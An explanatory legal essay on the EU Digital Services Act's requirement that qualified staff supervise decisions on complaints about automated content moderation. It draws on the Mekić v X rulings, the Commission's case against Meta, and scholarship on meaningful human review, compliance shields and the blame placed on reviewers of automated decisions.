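Software makes most decisions to remove posts from large social media platforms, since no workforce could read everything first. Unlike immigration departments, which insist that an official makes every refusal, the platforms don't claim that a person makes every removal decision. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets the duties of online platforms, allows software to remove a post or suspend an account by itself. It requires human involvement only when someone complains.

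### From removal to outside dispute settlement

Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a law firm's online copy of part of the Act, includes the articles that govern an appeal. It normally goes like this:

1. The platform restricts a post or account. It tells the user what it did and why, and whether software detected the content or took the decision.
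2. The user has at least six months to complain through the platform's own system, free of charge.
3. The platform decides the complaint and gives its reasons. If the complaint shows that the restriction was wrong, the platform must reverse it.
4. A user who disagrees can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator.

Users can also appeal minor measures, such as showing a post to fewer people. Someone who reported a post can appeal if the platform leaves it up. Most small companies are exempt.

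The outside body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to accept the result, and the user can still go to court. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. This count is weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong in general, since people who take a dispute this far probably have better cases than most.

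### Does "supervision" mean a person on every complaint?

Article 20(6), in the text published by Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to have "appropriately qualified staff" supervise decisions on complaints and forbids them from making those decisions "solely" by automated means. The rule does not apply to the original decision to remove content.

The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to read every complaint. Supervisors usually oversee work that others do. The Act's preamble also describes complaint-handling "systems", not complaints, as "subject to human review". On this reading, software could decide the complaints while experts examined samples and corrected the system.

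They also argue on practical grounds that a duty to look at every complaint could produce more rubber-stamping, because moderators already work to demanding quotas and people under pressure tend to defer to software. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid workforce that studies representative samples and feeds its findings back into the software.

The preamble's grammar supports the reading that staff need not examine every complaint, but a preamble can help to interpret an article and cannot override it. This reading gives little effect to the second half of Article 20(6), which prohibits decisions taken solely by automated means. If software rejects 40 complaints and a supervisor examines one, the other 39 rejections look like such decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR also covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and under the UK regulator's draft guidance, spot checks are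 not enough for meaningful human involvement.

A third reading gives both halves a purpose. A person takes part in deciding every complaint, but that person can be an ordinary moderator working under a qualified supervisor. This is probably the best reading of the text. It doesn't remove the danger of rubber-stamping, and a court that gave weight to the preamble could still prefer Griffin and Stallman's view.

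Read strictly, the rule also covers complaints that the user wins, so software could not restore a post by itself even when the removal was an obvious mistake. A regulator would have little reason to pursue a platform for restoring a post this way, unless the post harmed the person who had reported it.

### Qualified for which complaint?

The DSA does not define "appropriately qualified". The word "appropriately" suggests that the qualifications staff need depend on the complaint, so a platform would not need a lawyer to decide whether a comment was spam.

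The clearest requirement concerns language skills. The largest platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, including those who handle complaints, and describe the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise. A translation may convey a threat well enough but lose the sarcasm in a joke. A supervisor who can't read the language of a post can check whether the moderator followed the procedure but will struggle to check the moderator's judgement.

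Legal knowledge matters when the platform removed a post as illegal and not merely as a breach of its own rules. German law, for example, bans the display of Nazi symbols but makes exceptions for purposes such as art, teaching and reporting. A reviewer who knows only the ban may uphold the removal of a museum's photograph showing such a symbol. Local context can be just as important, because a word that is an insult in one country may be a politician's usual nickname in another.

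These requirements add to the general competence any reviewer needs. Griffin and Stallman would include the ability to understand what triggered the software and to explain its mistake in a way engineers can use. They also find it remarkable that the DSA contains almost nothing about moderators' pay, working conditions or training beyond what the largest platforms must disclose. A platform could hire well-qualified people but give them too little time to use their qualifications.

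### How the duty differs from Article 22

Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The DSA requires platforms to involve qualified staff in appeals and gives them no exemption for doing so. This duty applies even when the decision has no significant effect on the user, so it covers appeals over a hidden comment as well as a lost account.

The consequences of poor review also differ between the two laws. If a reviewer rubber-stamps an automated loan refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it. If a moderator rubber-stamps an automated decision on a complaint, the platform may breach Article 20(6) of the DSA, but that does not make the original removal unlawful.

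Both laws can apply to the same restriction. If software suspends the account a musician uses to sell concert tickets, for example, Article 22 probably covers the suspension. Where the platform relies on a contract or consent, the article entitles her to human intervention in her own case, which a supervisor does not provide by sampling other people's complaints.

The argument about "supervision" therefore matters most for less severe measures, for which the GDPR does not guarantee human review. Griffin and Stallman accept that account bans deserve more human involvement. They suggest that someone who loses all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to, and communicate with, a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam accounts.

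### What platforms must report

Platforms covered by the complaint rules must publish a report at least once a year with the number of complaints, their grounds, the decisions, the median decision time and the number of reversals. They must also describe their automated tools, with indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official language.

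A reversal rate is the share of complaints that the platform upholds. Like a lender's override rate, it does not show how carefully people reviewed the cases, as two invented platforms illustrate:

| | Complaints | Wrong removals among them | Reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong removals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Platform B | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 4.5% | 90% |

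Platform A has the higher reversal rate only because its software removes so many posts wrongly. The Act does not require platforms to separate reversals by people from reversals by software, so a high rate could come from a second program reversing the first one's decisions.

The median time is also ambiguous, because a complaint that takes three days may have spent nearly all of that time in a queue. Staff numbers cover all moderation, not just complaints, and a moderator who works in three languages may be counted three times.

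Verfassungsblog cites older worldwide figures to show the scale of moderation on the largest platforms, including that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months and that Facebook had 15,000 moderators. It also quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who wrote that even the decisions users appeal would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce".

That depends on how many people complain. If users challenged one in 1,000 of YouTube's comment removals, reviewers would have 1.16 million complaints to read in a quarter. At a minute each, that would take about 19,300 hours, or 54 people reading for 30 hours a week over 12 weeks. If users challenged one in 100, YouTube would need 537 people. If they also challenged one in 20 video removals, and each took ten minutes to review, YouTube would need another 208. These teams would be large, but hardly impractical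 compared with Facebook's 15,000 moderators. The cost would rise quickly if complaining became easier.

### Danny Mekić and X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, posted on X (formerly Twitter) about European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material. His post linked to a news article with the Dutch word for child pornography in its headline. X's detection system flagged the post, and his account and posts temporarily disappeared from search results, which is known as shadow banning. X did not tell him, and he learned of it when other users could not find him.

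X lifted the restriction five days later, after a further review found it unjustified, and again did not tell Mekić. Anyone who read Dutch could have seen within seconds that the post was about politics. But Mekić could hardly use a complaint system to challenge a restriction that X had not disclosed.

He brought two cases and won both in July 2024. In the first, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court applied the GDPR. X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court rejected this argument and held that human involvement begins only when a person assesses the restriction with the authority to change it and takes all the relevant data into account. This holding closely follows the Working Party's 2018 test and rules out the argument that a platform's engineers provide the human involvement in every complaint.

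The court found a significant effect because Mekić used the account professionally and had become harder to find. It added that X might have reported him to an American child-protection organisation, which could have led to criminal complaints or a ban on entering the United States. This second reason is weaker because X denied making a report and the court found too little evidence of one. The loss of professional reach was a better basis for the ruling, although the loss lasted only five days.

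The court objected that X had not told Mekić about the automated decision or properly answered his request for data. It ordered X to explain the decision and disclose his entries in Guano, X's log of actions taken on an account, or pay €4,000 a day. The court did not criticise X for restricting the account while the company investigated. The Dutch data protection authority was later stricter with Uber, whose automatic suspensions it considered prohibited in themselves.

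The second ruling came a day later in a small-claims case. The official summary of Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) lists an unfair term in X's conditions, a breach of contract, and breaches of Articles 12 and 17 of the DSA. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) explains that X had silently hidden the account from search suggestions and had not designated a single point of contact for users. Under Article 12, that contact point must not rely solely on automated tools. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believed this was the first ruling on the duty to give reasons under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act.

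Neither breach concerned Article 20(6), so the ruling does not settle what "supervision" means.

X handed over some information in August 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X also appealed, and it redacted large parts of the Guano notes as trade secrets. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled against X. The judges read the full notes and tested X's objections section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could not explain, for instance, why showing one user the labels on his own account would help anyone evade moderation. On 17 April, two Dutch members of parliament asked the government how it would ensure that X complied, according to Tweede Kamer (2026).

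The appeal court allowed X to withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because the times could help people who run bots. Users can still learn what happened and on which day. The exception does not appear to cover the times of human actions, which would be the most useful to a user who suspects that a reviewer spent only a few seconds on a complaint.

### The Commission and Meta's complaint system

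The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and opened proceedings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on 30 April 2024. On 24 October 2025, it provisionally found that Meta did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, because they could not explain why they were appealing or send supporting evidence (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). For example, someone whose page Meta had removed could not attach a document to prove that it was theirs.

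The defect was that the reviewer would see only what the software had already assessed, which even a well-qualified person with plenty of time could not have overcome.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promises to change the system. Users will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* states that the promises are legally binding and that Meta has four months to carry them out. Meta thereby avoided a possible fine on these points.

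The published commitments do not cover who reads the explanation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. Her group documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. The Commission says closing the case does not mean it found Meta compliant with all the rules. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission has no open proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint routes but could start new ones.

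In March 2026, Meta announced that AI systems would take over more moderation decisions, while people would keep a central role in the most critical ones, such as appeals against deactivated accounts. Human review matters most in those appeals, but Article 20(6) also covers complaints about single posts. For *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) asked Meta whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, but Meta did not answer that question.

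Her examples show why users doubt it. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, followed the link to appeal against the loss of his Facebook account and read that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not sent any. Ann Austin, who founded an arts platform in Hamburg, paid for subscriptions that promised access to human support and managed to speak to one person, who could not help. We cannot tell from these two accounts how Meta handles most complaints, but the message Soza Martínez received gives little reason to think that anyone had reviewed his case carefully.

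The new text box will also make Meta's reversal rate harder to interpret. Better evidence should raise the rate by helping reviewers correct more mistakes, but an easier form may lower it by attracting more weak complaints.

Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Among other measures, it suggested "adequate training and resources" for human reviewers (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This shows that the Commission is willing to comment on reviewers' working conditions, though the case is not about appeals.

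### One complaint among 120,000

Suppose a platform receives 120,000 complaints a week and has 100 reviewers who each read for 30 hours a week. They have an average of 90 seconds per complaint. One complaint comes from a Dutch teacher whose post quoted a news headline containing a banned word.

Ninety seconds is enough to review the teacher's post but not an account that the platform suspended because of months of activity. If 100,000 complaints concern short posts and take 1 minute each, 15,000 concern videos and take 4 minutes, and 5,000 concern accounts and take 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 235,000 minutes. The platform would need 131 reviewers to do this properly, about a third more than it has.

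It could instead let software decide all the complaints and have supervisors examine a random 3,000 for 12 minutes each, which would take 20 people. The chance that anyone read the teacher's complaint would then be 1 in 40.

To compare the methods, we assume that 10% of the restrictions in each group were wrong, a total of 12,000 mistakes. We also assume that unhurried reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, rushed reviewers 60%, and the software 40%, and that supervisors catch 90% of the mistakes the software missed in the sample they check. The mixed method uses people for videos and accounts, and software with sampling for short posts.

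| Method | Staff | Mistakes corrected that week | Does a person read every complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, properly staffed | 131 | 9,600 | Yes |
| Full review, rushed | 100 | 7,200 | Yes, briefly |
| Mixed | 95 | About 5,760 | Only for videos and accounts |
| Software with sampling | 20 | About 4,960 | No |

The ranking depends on the invented catch rates. If the software caught 70% of the mistakes, it would correct 8,400 by itself, more than the rushed reviewers would. A platform should therefore measure both rates before relying on sampling.

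Sampling can also reveal recurring faults in the software, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose 1,800 of the mistakes the software misses each week come from one fault, such as treating quoted headlines as the user's own words. About 45 of them would appear in the sample, enough for a supervisor to recognise the pattern. Engineers could then correct the fault and restore the other posts. Reviewers who each see a few such posts might restore them one by one for months without anyone noticing the cause.

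The sample can miss rare faults. If the software misreads a Maltese phrase and wrongly rejects 40 complaints a week, the sample would contain one of them on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. Supervisors would do better to draw a separate sample for each language and have someone who speaks that language check it.

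## When the reviewer shields the organisation or takes the blame

A platform whose moderators rush through 120,000 complaints a week can still say that a person read each one. Critics of human-involvement rules call this kind of role a compliance shield, which the organisation keeps mainly so that it can say the decision was not automated. They also argue that the reviewer takes the blame for errors the reviewer could not have prevented.

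Using a reviewer to shield the organisation harms the people affected by its decisions, because they lose legal protection, while misplaced blame harms the reviewer. Either can happen without the other. A lender might use its reviewer as a shield and never discipline them, or pay for careful review and then dismiss a reviewer who trusted a faulty credit report. In both cases, the lender exaggerates how much control the reviewer had.

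### Why a nominal human is worth paying for

Other laws besides the GDPR reward organisations for keeping a human in the process. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price give several examples in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation if it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. Duke University's developers worked with officials to make sure Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system, qualified. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to be able to do, not on what happens in practice.

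A human can also absorb liability. If a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis from software, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the developer. Some American courts have overturned purely algorithmic decisions because the procedure was unfair, but that argument is harder to make once a person has taken part in the decision.

A reviewer can shield an organisation only if the legal duties stop applying when a human takes part, employing the human costs less than meeting the duties, and nobody finds out how little the human does. Article 22 does stop applying if the human involvement is meaningful, and one reviewer's salary is a small expense for a lender that would otherwise have to abandon its process. Concealment is harder because, under the EU guidance, the UK statute and California's regulations, the test is the reviewer's actual role, so a signature alone is no defence in principle.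 In practice, these tests affect only the organisations that someone challenges, as Uber's win in 2021 and its loss on appeal in 2023 showed.

Nobody has to prove that an organisation wanted to use its reviewer as a shield. A lender with honest motives is still making solely automated decisions if its reviewer is powerless. If the reviewer is capable, the decisions are not solely automated, even if the lender hired the reviewer purely to avoid Article 22.

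### Blame without control

In a car crash, the crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this image to people who work with automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which was full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error". The accident had started with a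 clogged pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, but the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish argues that the design of the control room and the managers' choices limited what the operators could know and do, yet the public story concentrated on the operators. This can happen without anyone planning it. She does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. Her claim concerns how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable, and it does not fit every failure. In the 1980s, for example, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

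Wrongly refused loans resemble the Therac-25 cases more than a meltdown, because they come to light slowly, if at all, and rarely make headlines. The lender's reviewer is therefore more likely to be blamed by a manager than by the press. The access logs and signed notes that would prove human involvement to a court also let the manager identify who signed the refusal.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, connects this blame to the compliance shield. He uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human only rubber-stamps the result. In one of his examples, software analyses airline passenger records and social media data to estimate who might be a criminal, and police officers decide whom to search. The officers are free to ignore a suggestion, but Wagner argues that they will hardly ever do so, partly because the police also use the searches to check whether the software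 is choosing the right people. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while the software's developers are not.

The evidence for this example is thin. Wagner's claim that officers follow every lead rests on conversations with people who knew about the practice. He also cites a figure of 12 seconds per traveller, but it is for border checks in general. The reasoning is sound if the claim is true, because an officer who must carry out every suggested search does not decide whom to search.

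Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Most of them, such as too little time, training, information or authority, match what regulators now ask about. Heavy personal liability is a more unusual sign, which he takes to mean that the organisation employs the person to absorb it. Such liability is suspicious when the person has almost no power over the result. It is weak evidence on its own, since surgeons carry a great deal of liability and have real control.

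### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects even to rules that require genuine review. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input. His argument runs as follows:

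1. Governments treat risky algorithms as acceptable because a person will oversee them.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide this oversight.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and shift the blame for failures from the leaders who chose the systems to frontline staff.

Green's best evidence for the first step is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular because a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, defendants need better protection than the judge's discretion. A score could tip a close case without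 deciding it alone, so the court's position is not quite contradictory. But the court relied on the score having made no difference to Loomis's sentence, and so avoided asking whether discretion protects defendants when a score does change the sentence.

The second step depends on what "reliably" means. An imperfect reviewer may still be much better than none, even though experiments show that people often follow wrong advice and override good advice. Michigan, for example, used software called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

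Reviewers can catch most of the software's mistakes even when 44% of the accusations they confirm are wrong. Suppose the software makes 1,000 accusations and 930 are wrong. If reviewers confirm all 70 correct accusations and 55 wrong ones, 44% of the 125 confirmed accusations are wrong, yet the reviewers have stopped 94% of the mistakes. The true detection rate in Michigan is unknown, because the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest, but the figures are compatible with very useful review. They also support Green's position, because no agency should take people's wages on the basis of a process that is wrong almost half the time.

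Green illustrates the shift in blame with the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The technology companies blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and commanding officer had been disciplined. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The case is a good example of leaders escaping scrutiny, but a weaker one of people being blamed for an error they could not have avoided. By Green's own account, the match was clearly incorrect and the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, so both the detective and the chief can be at fault.

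Defenders of human review reply that people notice circumstances a system omits. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor may know that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. Making the software more accurate on average would not help if nobody enters that fact. Green answers that people give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. That objection is serious when a judge has to balance a risk score against other considerations, but weaker when a single fact settles the matter.

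Another reply is that a named decision-maker gives the affected person someone to address. A refused applicant can explain a gap in their income to a loan officer and ask for reasons. This helps only if the officer can act on the explanation. If the officer can only repeat that the computer won't allow the loan, the applicant has someone to be angry with but no real way to contest the refusal.

### What the human is there to do

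Many of these disagreements arise because the rules do not state what the human is meant to achieve. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles. A human might correct errors and bias, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the affected person's dignity, take responsibility, show that somebody has done something about automation, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people use the system.

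Human reviewers need different things depending on their role. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains the result must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it, and one who is there to absorb liability only has to be present.

The role also determines what counts as success. Suppose the lender's reviewer catches only 10% of wrong refusals but phones every applicant, listens to them and explains the decision honestly. That reviewer fails at correcting errors but may do well at giving reasons and treating people with respect. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should have authority and competence and consider the relevant data. These criteria suit a corrective role, but many scholars defend Article 22 on grounds of dignity. A regulator who does not know which purpose matters most cannot tell whether this lender needs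 a more accurate reviewer or already has a good one.

Naming the reviewer's role would not be enough, because one person often has several. Organisations may also describe a role as error correction when it serves to protect jobs or absorb blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require organisations to declare the role, reward a well-supported description with lighter scrutiny, and penalise a misleading one. The penalties are safer than the rewards, which would give organisations a reason to write a good description whatever their reviewers did, and so create a new compliance shield.

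### Placing responsibility on the organisation

Several respondents to the Dutch consultation asked how to keep responsibility for the whole decision-making process from falling on the assessor, according to the summary by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. PPC Land reports that respondents also warned against holding individual assessors accountable for errors caused by broader organisational choices. The authority's guidance covers workload, screen design and training, all of which the organisation controls, so holding the assessor alone responsible would make little sense.

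Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller that breaches the regulation must compensate the affected person for the resulting damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2024 case about unwanted advertising, the CJEU held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. A lender could therefore not defend an unlawful refusal by saying that its reviewer had ignored instructions. But this rule does not stop the lender from disciplining the reviewer afterwards.

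Duties on staffing and design address the causes of bad review. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it required developers to make oversight possible but did not require the organisations using the systems to train overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the adopted Act largely fills that gap. They also worried that a law focused on the overseer's abilities may overload that person and set them up for blame, and that concern remains.

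Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. Wagner points to the "just culture" in EU aviation rules, under which staff face punishment for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience. The Platform Work Directive similarly protects oversight staff from dismissal for doing their job. An employer's promise of protection may not be enough, because the threat can come from outside the organisation. In the United States, doctors who overrule a score that marks a patient as a high risk for opioid misuse may face prosecution for overprescribing.

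More recent work would move responsibility further from the reviewer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail and finds that the causes are often outside the human's control. It recommends that the law take this into account when assigning responsibility and avoid "scapegoating". *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability to those who build and deploy AI products, because contracts and the existing rules on negligence and defective products often limit their liability for harm.

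AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault.

An organisation can also blame its software for a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their own responsibility by letting a technology or process take the action. A lender could tell an applicant that the score determined the outcome and tell a regulator that the reviewer made the decision. If the lender is liable in either case, it gains nothing by changing its explanation.

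### Alternatives and their costs

Green would make government agencies show that oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would first justify using the system at all, which would rule out some uses no matter how accurate the software was. It would then test how people work with the system, first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with practitioners. Finally, it would publish its case and obtain democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

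Suppose the lender had to pass such a test. It takes 300 old applications for which it knows the right answer under its own policy. Loan officers working alone get 240 right, the software alone gets 261, and officers who see the software's proposals get 255. The proposals help the officers, but the officers' review makes the software's results worse by six files. That gap could easily be chance, so the lender would need a larger sample. At 12 minutes a file, the two groups of officers would already have spent 120 hours reading, and the lender would have to repeat the test whenever the score changed.

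If a larger test confirmed the result, the lender could not claim that its reviewers corrected errors. It would need an exception under Article 22 to remove them, and it would make more mistakes without the software. Green accepts decisions that are mainly automated when the system is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, so his approach could permit some automation that the GDPR prohibits.

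In its comments to the Dutch authority, the American policy group CAIDP proposed a stricter duty that would require organisations to shut a system down when human control is no longer possible. The table compares these proposals with the others.

| Approach | What it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner: apply the rules on full automation to rubber-stamping | Escape through a nominal reviewer | Regulators have to judge time, training and authority case by case |
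| Green: prove in advance that oversight works | Reliance on review that nobody has tested | Delay and repeated testing; laboratory results may not hold at work |
| Audits and discrimination checks whatever the human's role | Escape through any reviewer, good or bad | Careful organisations pay too, and an audit does not reopen an individual refusal |
| Liability for those who build and deploy the system | Blame that stops at the reviewer | It usually helps only after the harm, and someone has to bring a claim |
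| CAIDP: shut down systems that humans cannot control | Continued use of a failing system | Payments and decisions stop until staff can take over |

Wagner's proposal is already the official reading of Article 22 and part of the UK statute, so it mostly lacks enforcement. Green's proposal would do the most to expose useless review, but few small organisations could afford it for every tool. Duties that apply whatever the human's role are the most direct answer to the compliance shield, because adding a reviewer does not remove them. Their weakness is that they address patterns rather than individual decisions. A lender could pass an audit with a 2% error rate, and the applicants it got wrong would still need someone to look at their files.

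The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens combines the two kinds of protection in its conditions for automated risk selection, which call for both discrimination checks and a meaningful human assessment. A discrimination check can detect that the software selects too many people from one neighbourhood, which an official who sees one file at a time could hardly do. Human assessment is still needed because the check would not reveal that one of those people had only misplaced a comma.
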